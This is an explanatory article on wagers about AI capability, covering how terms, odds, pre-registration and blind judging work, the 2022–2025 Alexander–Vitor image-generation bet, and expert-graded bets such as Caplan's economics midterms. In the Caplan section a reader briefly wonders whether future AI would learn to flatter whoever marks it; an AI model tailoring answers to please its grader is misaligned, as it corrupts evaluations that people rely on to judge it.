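# Bets on AI capability: sealed questions, blind comparison with humans, and the choice of metric

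## What a bet on AI capability is and what its terms must settle

A capability bet is a wager on whether an AI system will be able to do a specified task by a specified date. Two people who disagree about the technology agree on a test and put up money, and the result decides who pays. People have made such bets about mathematics, household robots and image generation. One on image generation, between the blogger Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor, ran from 2022 to 2025.

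Many of these bets begin as arguments with no agreed way to decide who is right. In March 2025 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt posted a thread mocking the idea that AI would soon be better than people at everything, down to smelling flowers. The thread named no outcome that would count against him. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, the discussion that followed led to a bet on a specific question, whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, and by August 2026 Litt had conceded.

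### From a quarrel to a test

In an invented but typical dispute, Ana says language models will never really understand fiction, and Ben says they will within two years. If a model writes a fine essay on a new short story two years later, Ana can call it imitation. If the model botches the story, Ben can say a better prompt would have fixed it. Both replies are fair, because neither Ana nor Ben said what would count as understanding. Ana's "never" also leaves her with no date on which she could collect. "Models" might mean a free chatbot answering once, or a laboratory's unreleased system with search tools and a thousand attempts. And plenty of human readers misread fiction, so "understand" means little until somebody says which readers the model has to match.

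Operationalisation means turning a vague claim like this into a test whose result both sides must accept. One way is to use statistics that a government already collects. In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer did this when he offered to bet Alexander that the American economy would stay basically normal for three years. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's explanation that he chose unemployment, GDP and wages because terms such as AGI (artificial general intelligence) "let people move the goalposts endlessly". His concern is reasonable, but these statistics don't directly measure the capability in dispute, since a model could read stories better than any critic without changing the unemployment rate.

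If Ana and Ben want to bet on the reading itself, they need to settle ten things. The middle column gives a rough version of what they might write.

| Part | A first draft for Ana and Ben | The quarrel it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model explains characters' motives in unfamiliar stories as well as literature graduates do | Whether "understanding" meant something deeper |
| Date | The model answers by 31 December 2028 | Whether a success in January counts |
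| Systems | Any model on public sale, one attempt per question, no human help | Whether an unreleased model or a lucky tenth try counts |
| Questions | Forty, on stories that a hired author writes for the bet | Whether the model had seen the answers |
| Human group | Twenty paid graduates with the same stories and a time limit | Whether the people were experts or passers-by |
| Judges | Five readers who work for neither side and do not know who wrote what | Whether the judges favoured their own kind |
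| Metric | The share of paired comparisons in which judges prefer the model's answer, a tie counting half | Whether to count wins, points or errors |
| Threshold | At least 50% | Whether "nearly as good" is good enough |
| Resolver | A named third person whose ruling is final | Who decides when the terms run out |
| Stakes | Ben risks $300, Ana risks $700 | Who owes what, and when |

Some of these parts have standard names. The resolver is the person, panel or data source that decides who won, and the decision is called the resolution. The human baseline is the graduates' measured performance on the same test. The metric in the table is a win rate. Elicitation is the prompts, tools, attempts and budget used to get the model's best performance, and it is implicit in the line about systems. Ana would want less of it and Ben would want more, so they should agree on it before either sees a score.

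Real terms are longer than this. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one of them would occur by a given date. One was a robot that washes dishes and puts them away. To make that checkable, they capped the error rate at 1%, required a time within 120% of a human's, and named a blog post as the source for the human time. In a dispute, they would email the robot paper's first author. For their benchmarks (fixed public tests), they excluded any result from a model whose training data included test examples, a problem called contamination. Critics still complained that these were the wrong bets. Barnett replied that writing good concrete ones is "actually really damn hard", and that anyone with better ideas was welcome to offer them.

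### Odds as probabilities

The stakes carry information of their own, because odds correspond to a probability. Suppose a bettor risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and the event has probability *p*. The average gain is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, which is zero when

*p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

That value is the implied probability, the chance of the event at which the bet breaks even. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, give a racetrack example. A $7 bet on a horse at 4-to-1 against wins $28 or loses $7, so the implied probability is 7/35, or 20%. The same calculation works for bets about AI. In May 2025 Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, set $5,000 against $25,000 and stated the implied probability as 16.67%. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), three people put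 up $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, and two others put up $240,000 that it will not. The implied probability of that growth is 20%.

Ben risks $300 to win $700, so he breaks even at 30%. If he thinks the model has a 60% chance, he expects to gain 0.6 × 700 − 0.4 × 300 = $300. If Ana thinks the chance is 10%, she expects to gain 0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 700 = $200. Both would also expect to gain at any other price between 10% and 60%.

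Someone who sees only the signed terms learns much less. Ben's acceptance shows only that he puts the chance above 30%, and Ana's shows only that she puts it below 30%. Ana could narrow the range for Ben's belief by offering him worse odds until he refuses. If he would risk $500 to win $500 but not $700 to win $300, his belief probably lies between 50% and 70%. Willingness to take either side of a bet reveals even more. When the forecaster Nate Silver offered to bet a critic on the 2012 US election, the economist Alex Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that, at the odds implied by his own model, Silver should be happy to let a coin toss pick his side.

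The dispute over Barnett and Besiroglu's offer was about this point. They were answering a post whose author put more than 30% on the world having entered the last stretch before dangerous AI. For the 2030 date they offered 3:1 in their own favour, so a taker risked $3,000 to win $1,000 and needed to be more than 75% confident of winning. One commenter objected that a person could hold the 30% view and sensibly decline. Barnett replied that his milestones fell far short of AGI, so anyone who gave the post's claim 30% should give the milestones a much higher probability, and that he was also offering even money for 2026. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about how the milestones relate to the claim, which can't be derived from the odds. Another commenter read the 3:1 the other way round, as a bet against a 25% chance. Stating how many dollars each side pays if it loses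 avoids that confusion.

Even the bound that a bet puts on someone's belief can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that a person may bet to feign an opinion, may have different prices for buying and selling a bet, and may stop valuing the prize if the event happens. For example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended during the 1999 eclipse. A footnote in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* describes a view that matters more for AI, on which the price of a bet measures the chance that the event happens and the prize gets paid. That chance is lower if nobody can verify the event. Ben is strictly betting both that a model will pass this test and that the resolver will say so. If a laboratory keeps its best model for reading fiction in-house, Ben can be right about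 AI and still lose because the resolver can't test that model.

People also bet to hedge, so a bet may not show what they believe, as the economist Noah Smith argues in a passage quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*. A translator who thinks AI is unlikely to translate well might still bet that it will, to insure herself against losing income.

A bet also ties up money that could earn more elsewhere, so a longer bet requires more confidence. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern calculated how much more for Long Bets, a public registry of even-odds wagers whose stakes go to charity. He assumed that the registry's fund earns 3% a year and the stock market 7%. A bettor then needs to be 54% sure to justify a two-year bet and 73% sure to justify a ten-year one, compared with a nominal break-even of 50%.

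### Fixing the test early and hiding the authors

Good odds don't help a bettor if the other side can choose the test after seeing the results. Pre-registration, which means publishing the questions, rules and planned analysis before any result exists, prevents this. Medical trials illustrate the problem. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had declared their main outcome in a public registry in advance.

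Other things may have changed over the same period as registration, so the before-and-after comparison cannot show that registration caused the fall. Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo as the comparison, for example, barely moved, from 60% to 64%. The later group provides more persuasive evidence, because 12 of its 25 trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure *other* than the one declared. Without the declaration, their investigators could have led with that measure and called the trial a success. Ana and Ben would have the same freedom if they declared nothing in advance. With forty questions, three plausible ways of scoring and a few models to choose from, whoever is losing can probably find a combination that reverses the result. Unlike a drug trial, a bet also has the problem that questions published openly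 may end up in a model's training data. The usual remedy is to publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the file of questions, and withhold the file itself.

Blinding means hiding from the judges which answers came from a model and which from people. Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, gave 30 people identical wines under different price labels. The average pleasantness rating was 4.19 when the label said €3 and 5.21 when it said €18. A week later the same people tasted the wines blind and gave an average rating of 5.03. So the cheap label lowered ratings much more than the expensive label raised them. If the label "written by an AI" lowers the ratings of Ana's judges in the same way, Ben could lose with answers that the same judges would have liked unlabelled. Judges who are enthusiastic about AI could also unfairly favour his answers.

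### Whether betting is a good way to settle anything

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021) that "Bets advance our knowledge by clarifying contentions and raising the price of error." The clarifying comes first and may be the greater benefit. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* allows only a win or a loss, with no partial result, because this "helps force lucidity in the original terms". Don Geddis, a reader replying to a sceptical post on Econlib, wrote that when two friends try to write a bet down, they often find, before any money is staked, that they never disagreed and "were just talking past each other".

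Tabarrok argued in Marginal Revolution that a willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief, because a "bet costs the bullshitter more than the non-bullshitter". Aldous and Bruss give some mathematical support for the idea that bets reward accuracy. They model two people, A and B, whose estimates are right on average but noisy, who bet at a price halfway between their estimates and stake more when they see a bigger advantage. A's average gain is then proportional to σ_B² − σ_A², the variance of B's errors minus the variance of A's. The more accurate person profits on average, but can still lose a single bet about a single AI model.

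Caplan agrees that one bet is weak evidence. In *What a Bet Shows*, published on Bet On It, he compares a single bet to one tennis match and a betting record to a ranking, and offers his own record of 14 wins out of 14. If each bet had a 50% chance of winning, he would win all 14 about once in 16,000 tries. But a reader of his 2021 post complained that he bets on the status quo and finds people who will give him even odds on it. If each bet really had a 90% chance of winning, he would win all 14 about 23% of the time. So the record is good evidence that Caplan can spot overconfident people, but weaker evidence that he predicts the future better than a careful forecaster would.

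Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger and Caplan's regular opponent on this, doubts that small bets reveal anything. In an exchange with Tabarrok in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he wrote that he sees them as akin to sports loyalties, "not as a unique window into our real beliefs". Tabarrok replied that even small stakes change what people say, though his only evidence was that prediction markets with small stakes work well. Cowen also feared that an expectation to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". Caplan, quoting him on Econlib (2009), answered that it would tax only people who think out loud and then refuse to back down under criticism. That answer seems too quick, because the economist Scott Sumner has explained on Econlib that he declines to bet for reasons other than fear of being wrong. Winning $50 is not worth the aggravation to him, many of the bets that strangers would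 propose are too vague to resolve, and he can't be sure a stranger would pay.

Sumner's case is common. Gwern counted 29 registered bets on Long Bets after almost fifteen years, and about 207 open predictions that nobody had taken up. The unfinished bets held about $1.04 million, of which $1 million was in a single wager by the investor Warren Buffett. Gwern blamed the compulsory even odds, the stakes sitting idle, and poor upkeep of the site. The terms of an AI bet can fix the first two problems, but they can do less about most people's reluctance to put a disagreement in writing.

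The strongest objection to bets on AI is that the test may not measure what matters. One commenter told Barnett and Besiroglu that an AGI might rule every country on earth and still be unable to wash dishes. Barnett worried about the opposite error, because he saw "a huge gap" between AI doing well on a handful of benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy. He noted that whenever AI masters one benchmark, somebody usually invents a harder one. He conceded his side of the bet in March 2023, almost three years before the earlier of its two dates. He said the milestones had been poor predictions even for somebody who expected AGI to take a long time, so it would be a mistake to read his concession as a verdict on AGI.

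## The Alexander–Vitor bet on image generation, 2022 to 2025

Scott Alexander and Vitor negotiated, disputed and settled their bet on image generation almost entirely in public, which makes it the best documented bet on AI capability. The stake was small and the terms fit in one blog comment, but Alexander announced his victory almost three years early and had to retract it. He later lost contact with the person who had been grading the images.

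In June 2022 Alexander was trying to get DALL·E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, to design stained-glass windows. It could draw a raven, a key and a library, but it often put them together wrongly. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts as a description specifies. Alexander wrote that he expected such problems to go away after "a few months of future research". Vitor, commenting on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, replied that DALL·E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world. He thought truly solving these problems was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a general intelligence, and he offered to bet on it.

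### One prompt becomes five

Alexander first offered $100 that an AI could draw a single picture, of a woman in a library with a raven, before 2025. Vitor asked for three out of five prompts of similar complexity, in different domains. This was sensible, because success on one prompt is weak evidence of a general skill. Without the change, Alexander would probably have lost. In the images he later collected from the end of 2024, the best model got three of the five scenes right but failed to draw the raven picture as stained glass.

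Each of the five prompts that Alexander wrote combines a style with a scene:

- **Raven:** stained glass; a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth.
- **Cat:** oil painting; a man in a factory looking at a cat that wears a top hat.
- **Llama:** digital art; a child crossing a desert on a llama, which has a bell on its tail.
- **Fox:** 3D render; an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick.
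- **Farmer:** pixel art; a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in hand.

On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image model of the day, chosen by Alexander, and have it make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100. If the two disagreed, the essayist Gwern would judge, with a commenter called Cassander as the reserve. If neither bettor could get access to the best model, they would look at its developer's public demonstrations, and no money would change hands unless one bettor was obviously right.

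The stake was $100, the figure in both the original comment and the July 2025 post in which Alexander asked Vitor to pay. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI models, wrote in 2022 that Alexander stood to win $3,000. It gave no source, and it is unclear where it got that number. Alexander's 2022 post about the bet quoted the terms but left out the sentence about money, so a reader who had only that post would not have known the stake.

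The terms also had gaps. A reader of the original thread asked whether Alexander would get credit for odd but grammatical readings of the prompts, such as a child with a tail or an astronaut in lipstick. For example, "looking at a cat wearing a top hat" could mean that the man is wearing the hat. The terms did not cover a model that refused a prompt or a bettor who wanted to settle early, and both problems came up within three months.

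### Victory after three months

The strongest image models of mid-2022 were Google's Imagen and PARTI, and the public could not use either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 237*, Alexander asked anyone with access for help. A Google employee got permission and ran the prompts. Imagen would not draw people, so robots replaced the woman, the man, the child and the farmer.

In September Alexander published the results in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave Imagen three out of five, for the cat, the llama and the farmer. He admitted being somewhat lenient on the farmer because the model also had to draw a robot. PARTI got two, and would have got a third if the eleventh image had counted. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, got none.

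This claim had no basis in the terms, which provided for one test on one date. A bettor can concede early without permission, as Barnett did in his own AI bet, but claiming an early win requires the other side's agreement, and Alexander had not asked Vitor. He had also graded the pictures himself. Gwern was supposed to settle disagreements, but Vitor had had no chance to raise one.

Many of Alexander's readers took Vitor's side, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI offered to have the company's raters look at the images. Ten raters judged whether each image matched its prompt. Nine accepted the best cat picture, and seven accepted each of two others. The raters split five to five on the best llama picture, because some thought the object near the tail was a globe or doubted that it was attached to the llama. None of them thought any of the robots looked like a farmer or saw lipstick on any fox.

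Surge AI concluded that Imagen had clearly met only the cat prompt. Alexander and Vitor had never said how many judges must accept an image, but even if a tie counts as a pass, Imagen met only two prompts, one short of the three it needed. Alexander retracted his claim in *Open Thread 245* on Astral Codex Ten, and on 8 October he added it to the blog's public list of mistakes.

### Looking without the prompt and without the label

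Surge also showed some of the Imagen pictures to raters who had not seen the prompts and asked them to guess the prompts. In the published guesses, nobody put the bell on the llama's tail; one rater saw it around the neck and another saw it hanging from the snout. Raters placed the raven on the robot's head, took the key for a cane or an umbrella, and described the fox as standing on the astronaut's hand. Surge's writer admitted missing this last error, having expected the astronaut to hold the fox. Alexander was in a worse position to notice such errors, because he had written the prompts and had money on the result.

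Free description is too harsh a test of accuracy, though, because people leave things out. None of the published guesses for the cat picture mentioned a factory or said that the robot was looking at the cat, yet this was the one prompt that the panel of ten clearly passed. The method is better suited to checking a particular doubt, which is how Surge used it in 2024.

In a separate comparison, 20 raters saw Imagen's and DALL·E's pictures side by side for each prompt and scored on a five-point scale which set was more accurate. They did not know which model had made which set. They preferred Imagen on the raven and the llama, DALL·E on the fox, and DALL·E slightly on the farmer. The farmer result fits poorly with Alexander's own scoring, which counted the farmer as one of Imagen's three successes and gave DALL·E none.

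The raters' preferences are evidence that Imagen's lead was less consistent than a score of three to nil suggests, but they can't show whether either model's pictures met the bet's standard. One rater who preferred Imagen's farmers wrote that neither model had managed to draw a farmer at all. The cat comparison slightly favoured Imagen, with a lot of disagreement, partly because people could read the prompt as putting the top hat on either the robot or the cat. One rater explained that DALL·E was much better if the robot should wear the hat, and Imagen much better if the cat should.

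### Two out of five, and then no grader

In January 2024 Surge AI tested two newer models, with five raters and ten images per prompt. It reported that Midjourney failed on all 50 images. DALL·E 3 succeeded on two of the five prompts, with nine of ten cat images and two of ten farmer images correct, and got no images right for the other three. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311* reported that the models were "not quite there".

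Two of the fox pictures came close, so Surge asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. One person mentioned red lipstick in the first picture, but both published descriptions had the fox floating beside or in front of the astronaut. In the second picture the astronaut was holding the fox, but one person saw a cherry coming out of its mouth and another saw a tongue. Surge failed both pictures, each of which had only half of the scene right.

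Other people had also staked money or reputation on this verdict. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had asked whether a model would succeed during 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The question drew 85 forecasters and resolved No, although the community forecast on its page stands at 90%. Alexander puts the figure on prediction markets at 62% and describes the reaction there as outraged. Forecasters had to predict Chen's strictness as well as the progress of image models, and some of the anger suggests that people had thought only about the models. Chen's strictness is hard to attribute to bias against AI, because Surge's verdicts went against its own expectations both times. Surge called itself an "AI optimist" in 2022, expected models to get all five prompts right soon, and offered to raise the stakes.

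By the end of 2024, Alexander thought a model had passed. A reader had claimed success with Google's Imagen in September but had not posted the pictures. Alexander scored some related Imagen 3 pictures from December at three out of five. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he says he tried to reach Chen for confirmation and got no answer. Without Chen to grade the pictures, he let the bet run to its end date.

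Losing Chen did limited damage to the bet, because the terms made Gwern the judge, with Cassander as backup. The forecasting question had no backup, so if Chen had disappeared a year earlier, nobody could have resolved it. But without Chen, the December result, the first plausible pass since the retraction, rests on the opinion of the man who stood to win the bet.

On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o. Alexander scored the pictures five out of five, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet".

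| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022, scored by Alexander | The same images, scored by Surge | DALL·E 3, January 2024, scored by Surge | Imagen 3, December 2024, scored by Alexander | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025, scored by Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | No | No | No (0 of 10) | No | Yes |
| Cat | Yes | Yes | Yes (9 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Llama | Yes | Split 5–5 | No (0 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
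| Fox | No | No | No (0 of 10) | No | Yes |
| Farmer | Yes | No | Yes (2 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Even the last column required some judgement. Gwern was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, whereas Surge's raters had marked down orange-looking balls in 2024. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader could not see what made the background of the cat picture a factory, but agreed that Alexander had won. Another pointed out that the metal strips between the panes join up in real stained glass, and many of those in the stained-glass picture didn't. That reader would still have scored the result at four out of five, one more than Alexander needed.

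### What ten attempts per prompt did to the odds

Vitor came to think he had agreed to a bad rule. In the autumn of 2022, commenting on a post by the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, he wrote, "By taking only the best sample, the AI's job is made too easy." He had noticed this shortly after making the bet but thought it would be wrong to pull out over it.

It is easy to work out how much the rule helps. Suppose each image is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one image in ten is right is

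*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰,

and the chance that this happens on at least three of the five prompts is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

For the same bet with one attempt per prompt, put *p* in place of *q* in the second formula.

| Chance that one image is right | Chance of passing a prompt in ten attempts | Chance of winning the bet with ten attempts | Chance of winning with one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
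| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

A model that gets four images in five wrong is almost certain to win. Each side has an even chance when the model's success rate is about 7% per image, compared with 50% under a one-attempt rule. A reader of Alexander's final post similarly argued that three correct images out of fifty (6%) would be enough. That slightly overstates how easy the bet was, because the three images have to be for three different prompts. At a 6% success rate, the model would win about 43% of the time.

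The formula also assumes that all five prompts are equally hard, and they weren't. DALL·E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right in January 2024. If every image had had the same 22% chance of being right, the model would have won more than 99% of the time. It lost because nine of the eleven came from the cat prompt. Requiring success on three different prompts therefore gave Vitor more protection than the formula implies.

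With only ten attempts, the result for a model close to passing also depends heavily on luck. If DALL·E 3's true success rate on the fox was 10%, all ten pictures would fail about 35% of the time, and a second batch could easily have produced the one good fox that Alexander needed. Something similar happened with PARTI, whose eleventh image was correct.

By June 2025 the number of attempts allowed per prompt made little difference. Alexander reports that 4o produced all five pictures on the first try. A model with a 50% success rate on each prompt would do that only about 3% of the time, so 4o was probably good enough not to need the ten attempts the bet allowed. The generous limit would have mattered if the bet had ended in 2023 or 2024. How many attempts a bet should allow is a question about the choice of metric, but whatever the limit is, there is good reason to keep it clearly on record.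 When a reader asked in 2025 whether there had been a limit, Alexander misremembered it as five per prompt.

### Vitor's complaints

After the final post, Vitor accepted that he had lost and wrote a long comment about how Alexander had treated him. In September 2022 he had woken up to find hundreds of people discussing the bet "as a fait accompli, without my input on the matter". He had no blog or following of his own and found it hard to push back. He felt that Alexander had used him as a prop for blog posts. He also objected to the 2025 post's statement that the two had agreed to let robots stand in for humans, because he had never agreed to this.

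The older posts support Vitor on the robots. In a September 2022 post, Alexander himself described the robot requirement as "not-in-the-original-bet" and mentioned no agreement with Vitor about it. Vitor seems to have misremembered when he wrote that Alexander had apologised to various famous people in 2022 but never to him. The retraction that October includes the words "Sorry to Vitor and others". The apology was very short and appeared in a weekly notice, so Vitor may well have missed it.

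Alexander did better the second time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* he said that he had adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He called this bad behaviour and said that in his excitement he had forgotten that Vitor was somebody "who deserved to be consulted". Substituting robots for people did not change the final result, since the models could draw people by 2024. The early announcement did affect Vitor, and the terms would have prevented it if they had required both bettors or the judge to approve any announcement.

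Vitor wrote that he had been too pessimistic about the models, "but not by a lot". He thought the prompts had been a bit too easy and that he would have won with a two-year limit. The score on the last graded test before June 2024 was two out of five, which fits his claim about the two-year limit.

### Did the bet show what Alexander said it showed?

Marcus accepted that Alexander had won, but argued in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had proved something modest and then claimed something much larger. The bet was about five prompts, but the first sentence of Alexander's post described it as a bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus asked 4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. The model failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour.

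Marcus also raised the possibility of contamination. The five prompts had been on the internet for three years, so a developer could have trained a model on pictures made for them. He said this was why he had thought the wager "a stupid bet" in 2022, because a model can memorise a fix for any known problem without acquiring the general skill.

Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that his post had already dealt with everything except contamination. This is largely fair, although five prompts were too few to support the word "master". The post includes a harder prompt that 4o got wrong, with a fox that wears lipstick, holds a basketball and reads a newspaper while a raven sits on its shoulder. Alexander suggested that the model was struggling the way a person struggles to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and he admitted that he couldn't prove this. He had also been careful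 in 2022, when he wrote in *Open Thread 242*, in reply to an earlier attack from Marcus, that the results were only "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough.

Alexander gave readers two reasons to doubt that models had been trained on the bet's prompts. He said that the bet was not important enough for anyone to train against, and that nobody except AIs had ever made images for it. The second claim is wrong. In 2022 Surge asked its raters to draw robot farmers in cathedrals with red basketballs, and published some of the drawings. A few drawings of one scene would not have taught a model to draw the other four. Still, Surge's business includes helping to train image models, so it isn't far-fetched that somebody in the industry had trained a model on these prompts.

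His better answer was that 4o did about as well on new prompts of the same difficulty. One skeptical reader had suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit that wears eyeshadow, and found the resulting picture "soundly convincing". Marcus himself reported that 4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee, which is about as complicated as the prompts in the bet. He still wrote that the model succeeds on prompts people have discussed before and does worse on new ones. The failures he reported don't establish that, because his stage scene was both new and much harder than the bet's prompts. To tell whether novelty or difficulty caused the failures, someone would have to test unseen prompts matched for difficulty. A reader proposed that Gwern should have written some for the final test, and the bettors could also have sealed a second set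 in 2022.

A single picture is weak evidence of whether a model can or can't draw a prompt. One reader reported that Flux, an image model that people can run on their own computers, drew Alexander's harder fox prompt perfectly on the first try. Another reported that FLUX.1 failed nearly all five of the original prompts.

In 2022 Vitor called the bet a tool for stating intuitions "in a falsifiable way", closer to the playful early stage of research than to a proper experiment, and he never expected it to settle the larger question. It worked by that standard, because he had said that a fix looked AI-complete, and an image model then drew all five scenes although nobody had built a general intelligence. Anyone defending his original view can argue, as he does, that the prompts were too easy to capture it, but they have to say so openly.

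Marcus ended by offering Alexander another bet. He predicted that failures of compositionality "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027", and said that they should be obvious to a teenager. This bet would be harder to resolve than the $100 bet on five prompts, because they would have to agree on who searches for the failures, how long the search lasts, and how many attempts the model gets at each prompt.

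## Bets decided by an expert's judgement

Most claims about AI are harder to check than five pictures. Only someone who knows economics can judge whether an economics exam answer deserves an A, and only a mathematician can judge whether a proof belongs in a leading journal. People who bet on such claims sometimes name an expert to decide the bet by an unwritten standard. Three public bets on AI work this way, and in two of them the expert is also one of the bettors.

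| | Caplan–Barnett | Litt–Besiroglu | Marcus–Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | January 2023 | March 2025 | December 2024 |
| What AI must do | Get an A on five of six economics midterms | Write number theory papers as good as those in a top journal | Perform eight of ten tasks |
| Deadline | 30 January 2029 | March 2030 | End of 2027 |
| Stakes | $500 each | Litt $750, Besiroglu $250 | Brundage $20,000, Marcus $2,000 |
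| Implied probability that AI succeeds | 50% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge | Caplan | Litt | A panel that both bettors accept |
| Does the judge have money at stake? | Yes | Yes | Not if the bettors choose outsiders |
| Is the judge blind? | No | No | The terms do not require it |
| Status in December 2026 | Apparently open | Litt conceded in August 2026 | A year from its deadline |

### Caplan marks the exams

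In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, the economist with a long record of winning bets, gave ChatGPT the midterm from his latest labour economics course and graded its answers 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, he wrote that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria". One reader replied that anyone who reasons this way will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

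Matthew Barnett took the other side, although his own 2022 bet against very fast progress was still open. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he explained that the D had impressed him because ten years earlier software could rarely write even a coherent answer to such a question.

Under the terms of their bet, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI sits each exam once, and Caplan marks it as he would a student. Barnett wins if it gets an A or A− on at least five. Barnett paid his $500 at the start. If he wins, Caplan owes him $500, but it is unclear whether Barnett also gets his prepaid $500 back, because the terms mention returning it only if the bet is off. Presumably both men meant Barnett to end up with $1,000, since otherwise he would only recover his own money.

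If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or to another economist whom both sides accept. This check is limited, because Tabarrok can throw out an exam but can't change a mark, and the replacement is an older midterm that Caplan also marks. Caplan has put exams on his blog with model answers, so an older one is more likely to be in an AI's training data. Tabarrok at least doesn't side with Caplan on this question. Before the bet, he had told Caplan that existing AIs could already beat most of their economics students.

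Within three months OpenAI released GPT-4, and a reader of Caplan's blog gave it the same midterm. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan scored its answers 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He still wouldn't concede, because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning "via luck".

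These figures show how far one exam moved him. If an AI has probability *p* of getting an A on each exam, independently of the others, Barnett wins with probability

6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶.

If As and Bs are equally likely, Barnett's chance of winning is 11%. For it to reach the 85–90% that Caplan now gave him, the chance of an A, *p*, has to be about 88–91%.

Caplan first suspected that the A was due to contamination, because he had published the exam and his own answers in January and the post might have been in GPT-4's training data. Friends assured him that it was not, but he checked by giving the model the midterm from a new course he was teaching that spring, for which no earlier exams existed. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) called the model "the real deal" after it scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A, and beat every student.

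The fresh exam rules out contamination about as well as one exam can. The final test could still be contaminated, though, because the bet's terms allow exams that Caplan has already posted online.

### Two markers, both with money on the result

Caplan's readers criticised his marking more than the model's answers. One question asked whether an Effective Altruist, somebody who tries to give money where it does the most good, should fund a universal basic income or an experiment on one. Caplan gave GPT-4 10 out of 15, partly because it missed what he considers the real point of an experiment, to convince supporters of the policy that it is misguided. One reader accused him of taking off points for disagreement with his politics. Another wondered whether the next generation of AI would learn to flatter whoever marks it.

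The complaint about politics seems a fair criticism of the exam. It matters less for the bet, because the students had the same marker and GPT-4 still came first. But an A from Caplan partly measures how well someone can work out what Caplan thinks, so it is weaker evidence that AI understands economics than the grade alone suggests.

Barnett also tested GPT-4 on the first midterm and graded the answers himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan. Although he had bet on the model, he gave it fewer points than Caplan did.

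| Question | Caplan's mark | Barnett's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labour | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| Krugman on productivity and jobs | 10/10 | 7/10 |
| Licensing of car mechanics | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Landsburg on immigration | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Credit markets and staying in education | 4/10 | 10/10 |
| IQ and the return to college | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage | 17/20 | 8/20 |
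| Immigration and productivity | 15/20 | 9/20 |
| Total | 73 | 66 |

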